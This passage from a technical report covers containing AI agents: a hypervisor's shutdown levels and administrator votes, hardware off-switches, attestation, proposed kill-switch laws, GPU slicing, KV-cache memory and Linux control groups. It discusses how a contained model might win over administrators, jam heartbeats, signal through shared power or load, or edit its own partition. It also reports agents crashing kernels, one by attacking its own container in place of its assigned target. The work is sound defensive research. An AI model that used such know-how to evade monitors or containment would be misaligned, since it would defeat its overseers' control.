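| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but the switches also damage the cables | A vote, then new cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and supporting equipment | None |

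Level 3 is the most useful for an investigation because the hypervisor can read the model's memory, or send the model simulated messages and watch how it responds. At level 4, the power is cut, which erases the contents of ordinary memory.

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it. Seven administrators can do either from the control console, with five votes needed to relax it and three to tighten it. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators to get its isolation relaxed. It would also have to win over five to prevent a shutdown, since any three can order one.

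Suppose the model has a 10% chance of winning over each administrator, and each decides independently. The chance of getting five or more is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 1 in 5,700. Real administrators are unlikely to be so independent. If they all work for the company that sells access to the model, the same argument or the same manager might sway several of them at once.

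The low threshold for tightening is also a risk. With the same 10% chance, a model or a saboteur would get at least three votes about 2.6% of the time. As Mickens and colleagues state the rule, three votes are enough for any stricter level, including the two that destroy equipment. An operator might reasonably require more votes for those two levels.

The console and the hypervisor cores also send each other regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. A model therefore gains nothing by jamming the link to its administrators, but an ordinary fault in the link would also shut down the service.

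### Physical disconnection as a last resort

Edera finds the talk of burning data centres closer to science fiction than to engineering. Disconnecting the cables is a more ordinary measure and works even if the model has defeated all the software, but it is harder to arrange quickly than it sounds.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether US authorities could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that they could not do so quickly within the law. Officials might not know where the system was running. Even if they did, data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they were cut off from the grid. Guillotine avoids some of these problems because its switches are already in the building and the administrators have the authority to use them. The switches would have to disconnect the backup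 supply as well.

Outsiders can check that a data centre is off without going inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring its power use and possibly its heat. It also advises against putting AI chips in the same data centre as other important computers, because unplugging the building would stop both. In the example, moving payroll to another machine would not keep it running if that machine was in the same data centre.

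Shutting down an AI system can be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that if the system is doing a critical job such as driving, another system has to take over. An operator whose model controls industrial equipment would need a replacement ready before using level 4.

The chips could switch themselves off if nobody can reach the building. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed putting thousands of small security circuits in each AI chip, each controlling an essential operation. Every circuit starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid digital licence, and subtracts one for each operation. The circuit stops working when the allowance runs out. This is a hard budget for computation that someone outside has to keep renewing. Several parties could share control of the keys. Ten thousand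 such circuits would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not immediately stop the chip. A Guillotine heartbeat allows less time to repair the connection, but it stops a dangerous model sooner.

### Attestation and the proposed legal duty

Before the control console loads a model, it has to establish that the machine really is a Guillotine machine. It does this by remote attestation, which generally works as follows:

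1. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
3. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificates to check the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The random number stops the machine from replaying an old answer. A regulator's computer could repeat the check while the model is running, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely on the operator's word.

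Mickens and colleagues want tamper-evident hardware and regular in-person inspections, because a fingerprint of the software can't reveal that a technician has plugged in a wireless card. Inspectors would look for new equipment as well as damage to the old, since the model might have persuaded somebody to install more computing power. They would also check that the cable cutters and other destructive switches still worked.

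Attestation is already practical on existing hardware. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a sandbox for regulators with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. It blocks any agent action that is not on a list of permitted ones and produces signed evidence that several regulators can check independently. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time. However, Duddu and colleagues assume the AI models come from trusted sources and that the danger lies in malicious text from outside. They also exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, which Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to look for.

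Guillotine can't contain a dangerous model that a company runs elsewhere, so Mickens and colleagues want the law to require Guillotine-style hypervisors for models that pose a "systemic risk", a category in the EU's AI Act. Regulators would inspect source code and buildings, as inspectors do to verify nuclear arms treaties. A company that followed the rules could get a "safe harbour", which would reduce its legal liability if its model still caused harm. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, welcomed the paper as interesting research because many proposed AI safety policies lack a robust technical means of enforcement.

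Recent US proposals focus on the power to shut a system down rather than on the hardware around it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, still in a House committee in late November 2026, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that operators offer to others. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, where the Hugging Face breach began.

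California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a broader plan. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, independent experts would regularly test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use for automated AI research, and the state could restrict it if the risk was catastrophic.

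## GPUs, with fixed slices and a language model's growing memory

Guillotine treats a GPU as one device behind one port, which is too coarse for a company that wants several programs to share an expensive GPU. Administrators can divide many of Nvidia's current GPUs into fixed slices. Fixed slices work well for programs with steady demand, but a language model is a harder case because it needs more memory with every token it reads or writes, and nobody knows in advance how long its answer will be.

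In the running example, the agent has so far sent its requests to a language model hosted elsewhere. Suppose the company now buys one Nvidia B200, a GPU with 180 GB of memory, to run the model in-house. Payroll also wants to use the GPU to run a small neural network that reads scanned timesheets.

### Whole GPUs, turns and slices

The safest arrangement is to buy a second GPU and give each program its own. Red Hat, which sells software for running shared servers, says this provides the strongest isolation and the most predictable performance. The hypervisor uses the IOMMU to restrict each GPU to its own virtual machine's memory, as Jailhouse does with other devices. But GPUs in one server often have fast direct links to each other, and the operator has to partition those links as well. The timesheet GPU would also sit idle for most of the month.

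Time-slicing lets the programs take turns on the whole GPU. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other ways of sharing an Nvidia H100. The GPU does no useful computation while it switches between programs, which is partly why copies of Llama 3 used only 35% of the memory bandwidth when they took turns, compared with 58% in fixed slices. Red Hat warns that time-slicing gives up resource guarantees, even though the turns look a little like an aircraft schedule.

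Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time and can limit each to a percentage of the compute units. The programs still share the GPU's memory, bandwidth and cache. If one of them causes a fatal error, the others running at that moment fail too, so Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for separate users.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. As Nvidia's *Concepts* explains, an administrator builds each instance from memory slices, which hold about an eighth of the GPU's memory, and compute slices, which hold about a seventh of its compute units. A memory slice comes with its own part of the cache and its own memory controllers. The administrator can't choose arbitrary amounts. Nvidia's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists these sizes for the B200, apart from a variant with extra image-processing hardware:

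| Profile | Memory | Share of memory and cache | Share of compute | Most instances per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.23gb | 23 GB | 1/8 | 1/7 | 7 |
| 1g.45gb | 45 GB | 2/8 | 1/7 | 4 |
| 2g.45gb | 45 GB | 2/8 | 2/7 | 3 |
| 3g.90gb | 90 GB | 4/8 | 3/7 | 2 |
| 4g.90gb | 90 GB | 4/8 | 4/7 | 1 |
| 7g.180gb | 180 GB | all | all | 1 |

The H100 and H200 follow the same pattern. The smallest instance has 10 GB on the 80 GB H100 and 18 GB on the H200. The company could give the 4g.90gb instance to the agent's language model and the 3g.90gb instance to the timesheet network.

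The fractions are approximate. On a 96 GB H100, Schieffer and colleagues found 16 compute units in the 1g.12gb instance and 26 in the 1g.24gb instance, although Nvidia lists both as a seventh of the GPU. Seven of the smallest instances use 112 of the 132 compute units, leaving 15% of them idle and 17.5 GiB of memory unusable. The limit of seven instances dates from the A100, which had seven clusters of compute units. Nvidia kept the limit for the H100, which has eight.

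An auditor could repeat the test that produced these counts. Schieffer and colleagues wrote a program whose blocks of work each fill one compute unit for a fixed time. They ran it with one block, then two, and so on, until the running time doubled. This happens when there is one more block than compute units, because the extra block has to wait for a free unit. The results always matched the figures from Nvidia's management tool.

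### What has to stop before the slices change

Every program has to stop using the GPU before an administrator turns MIG on. Nvidia's *Host MIG Provisioning* includes monitoring programs in this rule, so the auditor's tools may have to stop too. The A100 also needs a reset, while the H100 and later GPUs do not.

After that, the administrator can replace an idle instance while the others keep running. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) gives the example of a GPU with a four-slice and a three-slice instance. If the three-slice instance is idle, the administrator can replace it with a two-slice and a one-slice instance. But if the company wanted to give payroll the larger instance on payday, it would have to stop both programs, and the language model would lose everything it had in GPU memory.

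Whether a new instance fits on a GPU depends on where the free slices are as well as how many there are. On an A100, a three-slice instance can start in only two places, so a small instance in the wrong spot can block it even when enough slices are free. Nvidia's *Getting Started with MIG* shows an attempt to create four instances that fails for lack of resources, then succeeds when the administrator lists the largest one first.

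The same guide warns that the instances disappear when the machine reboots. An operator normally needs a start-up script to recreate them, so an auditor should check the script as well as the current layout. The guide also warns that, although only the administrator can change the layout by default, anyone who gets permission just to read a particular configuration file can create and destroy instances. A contained agent with that permission might be able to change its own partition.

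Some newer software moves away from fixed layouts by design. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* documents a driver that creates and destroys instances as programs request them. When the driver starts, it destroys any instances it did not create, so an administrator would lose an audited layout set up by hand.

### What the instances still share

Nvidia's product page describes each instance as "fully isolated", with its own memory, cache and compute cores. Measurements largely support this for GPU memory bandwidth. The smallest instance that Schieffer and colleagues tested reached 406 GiB per second, about an eighth of the full GPU's 3,175. Each instance has its own memory controllers, so its neighbours should not be able to fill its queues the way hostile programs did on the AMD server in the earlier experiments. But Schieffer and colleagues ran only ordinary scientific and AI programs,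 so their results don't rule out worse interference from programs tuned to cause it.

The instances do share a power supply. One copy of a language-model training program running on the whole GPU drew 500 to 650 watts, within the GPU's 700-watt limit. Seven copies, each in its own instance, together exceeded the limit, and the GPU periodically slowed its clock. This creates another form of Lampson's load channel, because an agent could slow its neighbours by running a heavy workload, and a neighbour that timed its own work might detect the slowdown.

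Slicing does not always make the power problem worse. A simulation of a quantum computer hit the power limit when it had the whole GPU, but seven copies in separate instances stayed below it, peaking at 670 watts, because each had too little memory bandwidth to run at full speed. *Mosaic* (2026), which presents a system for predicting slowdowns when programs share a GPU, found that power throttling was relatively infrequent but varied between GPU generations and systems, so an operator would need to measure it on the specific machine.

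MIG instances also share the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Schieffer and colleagues tested this connection on a Grace Hopper system, which joins an H100 to an Arm processor. When a program moved data with the GPU's copy engines, which MIG divides among the instances, the smallest instance reached only 13% to 14% of the speed available without MIG. When the instance's compute units read and wrote the Arm processor's memory directly, it could use the connection's full bandwidth in one direction. The 13% to 14% limit therefore applies only to programs that use the copy engines. On servers with the more common PCIe connection, the instances share that connection too.

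GPUs keep recent address translations in a small cache called a TLB. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has a co-author at Nvidia, reports that all MIG instances also share the last level of this cache and can slow each other down there. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that on the GH200 version of Grace Hopper, information can leak between instances through shared hardware and driver code for moving data to the GPU. Nvidia replied that it does not consider this a security issue.

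The shared component that matters most with a hostile agent is the driver, the software through which programs give the GPU work. Red Hat notes that MIG instances use one driver. If the agent and payroll run in containers on one Linux system, a flaw in that driver could undo the hardware separation between them. Running them in separate virtual machines, each with its own driver, can reduce the risk. Nvidia's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types* lists two options for virtual machines, a fixed MIG slice or a time-sliced share of the GPU.

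Auditors can check the size of an instance more easily than its activity. On the A100, Nvidia's standard management tool can't show how busy each instance is, so the operator needs a separate monitoring program. The H100 can report activity per instance. Power use per instance is harder to check because the GPU measures only the total for the whole chip. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) proposes estimating each instance's share from a model of how different kinds of work use power, and splitting the idle power according to instance size. Such an estimate may be accurate enough for billing, but it would be weak evidence that an agent stayed within a power budget.

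### One pass or thousands

The timesheet network and the language model put very different demands on their instances. The network processes each scanned page in one pass with a fixed sequence of operations, so pages of the same size take the same computation and memory. An engineer can measure the computation for one page and multiply by the number of pages to get a good estimate for payday.

A language model begins in a similar way, by processing the whole prompt, in one pass if it fits, and producing the first token of the answer. The server then runs the model once for each further token, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length. An answer of 20 tokens takes about 20 passes, and one of 8,000 tokens takes about 8,000. The amount of computation in each pass is nearly predictable, but the number of passes depends on what the model writes.

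The work in a pass is only nearly predictable because it grows slowly with the length of the text. For each token, every layer of the model computes a *key* and a *value*, which are lists of numbers the model uses when processing later tokens to find relevant earlier tokens and take information from them. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them on every pass. Each new token adds to the cache, so each pass has to read more of it.

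The cache grows by a fixed amount per token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 in the formula counts the key and the value. A head is one of several units in a layer that look back over the text in parallel, and the head dimension is the length of each of its keys and values. In many current models, groups of heads share keys and values to save memory. Nvidia's *KV Cache System* explains that the server stores one set of keys and values per group, so the formula uses the number of sets rather than the number of heads.

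For a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB.

With the same model on the same GPU, a conversation of 2,048 tokens takes 640 MiB of memory, and one of 131,072 tokens takes 40 GiB, 64 times as much.

Sharing keys and values between heads saves a lot of memory. If the same model had 64 heads, each with its own keys and values, a token would need 2.5 MiB and the long conversation 320 GiB, more than the whole B200 holds. The 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an older model, has only 40 layers but needs 800 KiB per token because its heads don't share. Some models also save memory by limiting how much of the earlier text certain layers can use. In those layers, the cache stops growing once the text exceeds the limit.

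Suppose the model's weights and working memory leave 20 GiB free in the agent's 90 GB instance. That is enough for 65,536 tokens, which could be 32 conversations of 2,048 tokens each or half of one conversation of 131,072. The number of conversations that fit depends on their length, and agents tend to have long ones because the result of every tool call is added to the text.

### Reserving memory for the longest answer

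The straightforward way to guarantee enough memory is to reserve it. Before 2023, language-model servers commonly reserved one continuous block of KV cache memory for each request, large enough for the longest text the model could handle. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of this memory held data from actual tokens in the systems they tested.

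Most of the rest of the memory was empty for one of three reasons. Some was reserved for answers that ended early and would never need it. Some was reserved for tokens that the model had not written yet. Some was in gaps too small for other requests to use, which formed because requests could reserve blocks of different sizes.

One of their test machines had an A100 with 40 GB of memory, which held the 13-billion-parameter OPT model and left 12 GB for the KV cache, enough for about 15,700 tokens. If every request reserves the model's maximum of 2,048 tokens, only seven requests fit, even if they all turn out to be short.

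PagedAttention, the method that Kwon and colleagues proposed, borrows an idea from operating systems, which give programs memory in small pages that can lie anywhere. The server divides the KV cache into blocks for a fixed number of tokens and hands them out as they are needed. With blocks of four tokens and a prompt of seven, it works like this:

1. The server takes two free blocks from anywhere in the cache and lists them in a table for this request. The first block holds four tokens of the prompt and the second holds three.
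2. The first token of the answer goes into the empty place in the second block.
3. The next token has no place left, so the server takes another free block and adds it to the table.
4. When the answer ends, all the blocks become available to other requests.

The only waste within a request is the unfilled part of its last block. AMD's *ATOM scheduling & KV cache guide* describes a current server whose blocks hold 16 tokens by default. At that size, a request to the 80-layer model would waste space for at most 15 tokens, or 4.7 MiB. Reserving space for 131,072 tokens would waste 39.4 GiB if the conversation ended at 2,048.

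Kwon and colleagues built a server called vLLM around the method, and it handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems with the same delay per request. Paged memory has since become standard in this kind of software, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

Blocks also let requests share memory. If a hundred requests start with the same instructions, the server can store the keys and values for those instructions once. This saves memory but weakens isolation between users. A request whose beginning is already in the cache gets its answer sooner, so an agent might learn from the response time whether someone else had recently sent the same text.

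Paging is a form of overcommitment. The server accepts more requests than it could finish if all of them grew to the maximum length, on the bet that most will stay short. But the bet takes place within a fixed total. When vLLM starts, it claims a set share of the GPU's memory, 90% by default, and whatever the model doesn't need becomes the KV cache. A user's start-up log in *Max_model_len vs GPU memory Usage*, a thread on the vLLM forum, gives the figures for a small GPU:

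| | GiB |
|---|---|
| Total GPU memory | 14.56 |
| Share that vLLM may use (90%) | 13.11 |
| Model weights | 6.02 |
| Working memory and other overhead | 1.31 |
| Left for the KV cache | 5.78 |

According to the log, 3.30 requests of 16,384 tokens would also fit. The user had expected a shorter maximum length to reduce the server's memory use, but it didn't. The server reserves the same total memory either way, and the maximum length only affects how many full-length requests fit in it.

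### When the cache is full

If the 32 conversations in the agent's instance each grow from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, they need 40 GiB of memory but have only 20 GiB. The language model can't use the timesheet network's memory, because that memory belongs to another instance. The server has to free memory within the agent's instance, and current servers have several ways to do this.

New requests wait in a queue. The server can also discard the stored keys and values of finished requests, which it had kept in case a later request began with the same text. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM discards the least recently used blocks first, according to Nvidia's developer blog.

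If that isn't enough, the server interrupts a running request and takes its blocks. The original vLLM interrupted the most recently arrived request first. It took all of a request's blocks or none, because writing the next token requires the keys and values of every earlier one. Kwon and colleagues offered two ways to resume. The server could copy the blocks to the computer's main memory and bring them back later, or it could discard them and recompute them. Recomputing is faster than generating the answer was, because the server still has the text and can process the prompt and the unfinished answer together as one long prompt, instead of one token at a time.

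vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* states that the current version recomputes by default, because this has the lower overhead. The user sees a pause in the answer but doesn't lose any text. The server writes a warning to its log and keeps a running count of interruptions, so an auditor can find out how often memory ran short.

Such shortages can appear suddenly. *KV Cache & Memory Management*, the guide to inference-sim, a program that simulates these servers, notes that interruptions rise sharply once the cache falls below a certain size. That size depends on the length of a typical request, so an operator who tested the server with short questions could be surprised by interruptions when agents started sending long documents.

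None of this breaks the limit on the slice, but it can harm whoever shares the server. If several agents use the same copy of the model, one of them can fill the cache with long conversations and make the others wait, even if every request is within the server's length limit. The other agents can also notice the delay, so the first agent can use it to signal to them. Giving each agent its own slice would prevent this, but every slice would then need its own copy of the weights. In the company's example, the weights take up most of a 90 GB instance, and the GPU has only two instances of that size.

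### Maximum lengths and admission control

An operator can restore a guarantee by limiting both the length of a conversation, including the prompt, and the number of conversations that run at once. No started request will run out of memory if

number of requests × maximum length ≤ tokens that fit in the cache.

With room in the cache for 65,536 tokens, the company could allow eight conversations of up to 8,192 tokens each. If the average conversation has 2,048 tokens, three quarters of the cache will be empty on average, and the server will handle eight conversations instead of the roughly 32 it could handle with paging and no limit. The guarantee therefore reduces the number of conversations by a factor of four, the ratio of the maximum length to the mean.

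The limit on length also supplies something the agent lacked in the discussion of aircraft computers, a worst case for a single answer. If every pass takes at most 25 milliseconds, the model needs at most

8,192 × 0.025 seconds ≈ 205 seconds

to write an answer once it has started.

Current servers offer these limits as ordinary settings. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* describes one for the maximum length of a conversation and another for the share of GPU memory the server may use. vLLM can also calculate how many full-length requests fit in its cache at once. In an example from vLLM's documentation, the result was 10.59 requests of 4,352 tokens, and the documentation recommends setting the limit to 10 requests.

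Admission control applies the same reasoning each time a request arrives. Nvidia's *Useful Runtime Options* describes two policies that operators of TensorRT-LLM can choose between. Under the default, "guaranteed no evict", the server never pauses a request that it has started. Under "max utilization", it packs in as many requests as possible and may have to pause some of them. xLLM's *Zero Evict Scheduler* falls between these two. Before it admits a request, it simulates the coming rounds to check whether the request would force out another one, assuming a maximum answer length that the operator sets. The simulation can account for requests that finish and free their memory before others reach their peak, which the simple multiplication above ignores.

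The operator's limits on length and numbers are easy for an auditor to read, but they are weaker than the limits of a MIG instance because they are program settings that anyone who can restart the program can change. They also apply to only one request at a time. An agent that reaches 8,192 tokens can summarize its work and start a new conversation, so limiting its total use requires a separate budget for tokens or money.

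### How much flexibility a fixed slice can afford

Fixed slices often waste less capacity than giving one program a whole GPU. Schieffer and colleagues ran seven copies of each test program at once and compared this with running them one after another on the full GPU. Across the different ways of sharing, average throughput was about 1.4 times higher. With seven MIG instances, throughput rose most, to 2.4 and 2.5 times, for two programs that had left most of the GPU's compute units idle. Programs that already kept the GPU busy gained nothing or lost up to 5%. Running the copies on seven MIG instances used, on average, 63% of the energy needed to run them one after another.

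Memory is wasted when a program doesn't fit the available instance sizes. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at half precision (2 bytes per parameter), so on the 96 GB H100 it needs a 24 GB instance and leaves a third of it empty. Schieffer and colleagues propose keeping the smaller instance and moving some of the data to the main processor's memory. This would use the connection that all the instances share, so it would recover some memory but weaken isolation.

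Other researchers try to make the slices more flexible. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) describes a controller that resizes instances and moves programs away from busy PCIe connections. *Flex-MIG* (2025) leaves the layout alone and runs one job across several small instances, which avoids emptying the GPU to change the layout. To make this fast, it opens direct communication paths between instances on the same GPU. Those paths are harmless when all the instances work on one job, but an operator containing a hostile agent would want them closed.

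A fixed slice with flexible memory inside it is probably the better compromise for containment. The auditor then only has to check the boundary between the agent's model and the timesheet network, and doesn't have to predict how long any answer will be. Within the slice, the server can hand out memory blocks, queue requests and recompute caches without a new audit each time. The company should add strict limits on length and on the number of requests if agents that don't trust each other share the model, or if somebody depends on an answer arriving on time. The agent's tools need their own limits, because the programs they start use ordinary memory that MIG doesn't control.

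Slices don't help with the largest models, which don't fit on one GPU. vLLM splits such a model across several GPUs, which have to exchange data throughout every pass. The natural partition is a group of whole GPUs with the links between them, and the operator has to cut the links to every GPU outside the group. Red Hat reports that most failures in shared GPU systems come from mismatched layers of isolation, not from hardware limits. In its example, a server has two groups of four linked GPUs, but the scheduler has no information about the groups. It might give one program a GPU from each, although the hardware keeps the groups apart. An auditor therefore has to compare which GPUs the hypervisor has assigned, which links are open, and which GPUs the scheduler treats as a group.

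## Coding agents in Linux containers, with measured demand against fixed limits

An agent's tools, such as compilers and test programs, usually run in containers, and Linux limits a container's resources through control groups. Measurements from 2026 show that a coding agent's memory demand is very uneven. Reserving enough memory for the peak leaves most of it idle, but setting a hard limit near the average will kill programs mid-task.

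### How control groups set limits

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel measures and limits together. The groups form a tree, which administrators see as nested directories with a file for each setting. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same group, so an agent can't escape a limit by splitting its work among many programs. A group lower in the tree can have stricter limits than the groups above it, but Heo explains that it can never override theirs.

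On the example server with 8 cores and 64 GB, an administrator could set up the agent's group like this:

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "+cpu +memory" > cgroup.subtree_control
mkdir agent
echo 40G > agent/memory.high
echo 48G > agent/memory.max
echo "600000 100000" > agent/cpu.max
echo 4127 > agent/cgroup.procs
```

The second line turns on the processor and memory controls, and the last line moves the agent, here process 4127, into the new group. The "cpu.max" setting lets the agent's programs use 600,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of real time, which is six cores' worth. Once they have used it up, they wait for the next period.

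The soft limit here is 40 GB. The kernel never kills a process for exceeding it, and in extreme conditions usage can keep rising. If usage reaches the hard limit of 48 GB and the kernel can't reduce it, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group. That process may be a compiler, in which case the agent survives. Another setting, "memory.oom.group", makes the kernel kill the whole group or nothing. Usage can temporarily exceed even the hard limit in certain circumstances.

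The administrator can also act on the whole group at once. Writing 1 to "cgroup.kill" ends every process in the group, including any that the agent starts while the kernel is carrying out the command. Writing 1 to "cgroup.freeze" stops them all until someone reverses the command. Freezing leaves the agent's memory in place, which lets an investigator examine it but doesn't free any for other work. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek frees this memory on the platform where it trains its agents. When a training job stops temporarily, the platform freezes the job's containers and then moves their memory to disk. Each container resumes when it next receives a request.

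### Adjustable limits and a shared kernel

Changing a static partition requires restarting the machine or at least destroying the agent's cell. With control groups, the administrator can lower the agent's limit from 48 GB to 32 GB on payday by writing one number to a file, and the agent keeps its work. But if the agent is already using 45 GB, the kernel has to free 13 GB immediately or start killing processes.

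The file shows only the current limit, so the auditor also needs a log of the changes. The kernel itself records the group's highest memory use since its creation and the number of times it slowed or killed the group's processes. Heo describes the accounting as "not completely water-tight". For example, when processes in two groups use the same memory, the kernel counts it against only one group, and nobody can predict which.

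The agent must not have permission to write to its own limit files. An administrator can safely let the agent manage the groups below its own, because the agent can then divide its allowance but not increase it.

The bigger difference from a static partition is that all the containers share one kernel. Huang and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek's agents searched every file on the system, including a special file that exposes kernel data, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine as an exercise, but ran the attack in its own container and crashed the kernel there. Limits on memory and processor time would not have prevented either crash. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which puts a second barrier between a container and the physical server.

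Agents can also exhaust resources that nobody thought to limit. One ran "yes", a command that prints the same line forever. The platform recorded every command's output, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.

Ordinary control groups don't remove interference either. On DeepSeek's test machines, an agent playing chess took 45.2% longer per step when low-priority work used half the machine's capacity. Scheduling rules that kept unrelated work off the same physical core reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining slowdown mainly to lower clock speeds and contention for the cache and memory bandwidth, and they consider it tolerable. That is reasonable for a company protecting its own jobs from each other, but the remaining interference leaves a covert channel open.

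### How much memory coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the processor and memory use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 144 runs of software engineering tasks. The agent used GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on a local GPU, in 111 runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed over the internet, in the other 33, which repeated some of the same tasks. Each run took place in its own container without resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. They recorded usage once per second and noted when each tool call began and ended.

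The agent program itself needed about 185 MB of memory throughout. Tool calls added bursts that typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds. Memory use changed by as much as 2.9 GB between consecutive samples, which were taken once per second, so shorter spikes may have gone unrecorded.

The most extreme case was a task on pydicom, a library for medical images. The task's memory use peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a peak-to-average ratio of 15.4. This is the study's headline figure, but it comes from one task and is weak evidence about typical tasks.

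Memory use depended most on the command being run. With Haiku, memory spikes from running tests reached 518 MB at the 95th percentile, while commands for the version-control program Git added 13.5 MB on average. Both kinds of command run through the same tool, the Bash shell, so a limit based on the tool's name would be the same for both.

Demand was also hard to predict. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks, a factor of 20. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent found a different solution each time. Longer conversations took more time but did not reliably use more memory.

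The agents also ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks. Memory could build up during these retries, by 502 MB in the worst case, so a limit high enough for the first attempt might be too low for a later one.

Processor use was much lower, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Zheng and colleagues calculated that if each agent reserved 2 to 4 GB of memory, the machine would run out at 32 to 64 agents, with less than 36% of its processing capacity in use.

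They did not run that many agents together, however. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested concurrent requests in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* and found that the effect varied by benchmark. On one coding benchmark the processors became the bottleneck. On another it was the disk, which was already writing about 200 MB per second, close to its maximum, at the lowest request rate. A third showed no noticeable slowdown. An operator who limited only memory and processor time would have missed the disk bottleneck on the second benchmark.

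Their coding containers also needed far less memory than Zheng and colleagues' did, partly because these containers held only the tools and not the agent program. Memory use peaked at 9 to 156 MB, which was 2 to 4 times the average. For other kinds of agent, memory use was almost constant. A tool that searched a large collection of documents used about 98 GB, with a peak within 1% of its average, so a reservation would waste very little memory.

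DeepSeek's production figures also show low average processor use. About 90% of its sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, and a single server has run 3,200 containers at once.

### Three mismatches with existing controls

Zheng and colleagues argue that existing controls fit this pattern of demand badly in three ways.

The first is granularity, because operators normally set one limit for the whole container, but needs change with every tool call. Setting the hard limit at the peak and reserving that much wastes over 90% of the memory in the most extreme cases measured. A hard limit near the average kills test programs. A soft limit on the container may slow both the agent program and the test program, because the kernel can't tell their memory apart.

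The second is responsiveness. Some operators run programs that watch for memory pressure and then adjust limits or kill a container. Zheng and colleagues say that this takes tens of milliseconds, by which time a burst of memory use may be over. That seems overstated for bursts lasting one or two seconds. The speed of growth is a better reason for concern. At 3 GB per second, the fastest rate they recorded, a program gains 150 MB in 50 milliseconds, which may be all the spare memory the machine has. Tools that take minutes to resize a container are clearly too slow.

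The third is adaptability. Automatic tools often set limits from past use, but an agent may approach the same task differently each time. Later work suggests that this problem is partly solvable. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict each action's memory needs from the command and the task so far. It identified 82.9% of the actions that would use more than 1 GB, and 77.3% of its warnings were correct. Predictions based only on the previous action's memory use identified 48.8%. Operators can therefore learn a good deal about memory needs from the command, but a model that misses about one heavy action in six can't replace a hard limit.

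### What it costs to kill an agent

Killing a program at its limit does little harm if a fresh copy can take over. Zheng and colleagues list three problems with doing this to a coding agent. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time in their experiments. The agent's conversation, including everything it has learned about the task, is lost if it exists only in the container's memory. And the new attempt may follow a different path, so it won't necessarily reach the point where the old one stopped.

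They conclude that operators should try slowing or freezing agents before killing them. They also state that nobody can save the conversation and move it elsewhere, but other systems do this. Anthropic's hosting documentation describes an external store from which a new container can resume a session, and warns that without one, the transcript is lost when the container shuts down. In its recent training runs, DeepSeek keeps the agent outside the GPU job that runs the model, so interrupting that job doesn't end the agent's work.

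Zhang and colleagues went further and deliberately shut down sandboxes between actions. Their controller keeps the conversation, and a separate disk keeps the files. It shuts down a sandbox only if no program from the last action still needs to be running. In tests with live agents on one set of programming tasks, no program needed to keep running after 93.4% of actions. The system shut down sandboxes about 397 times per experiment, which added 805 seconds in total, or about two seconds per shutdown.

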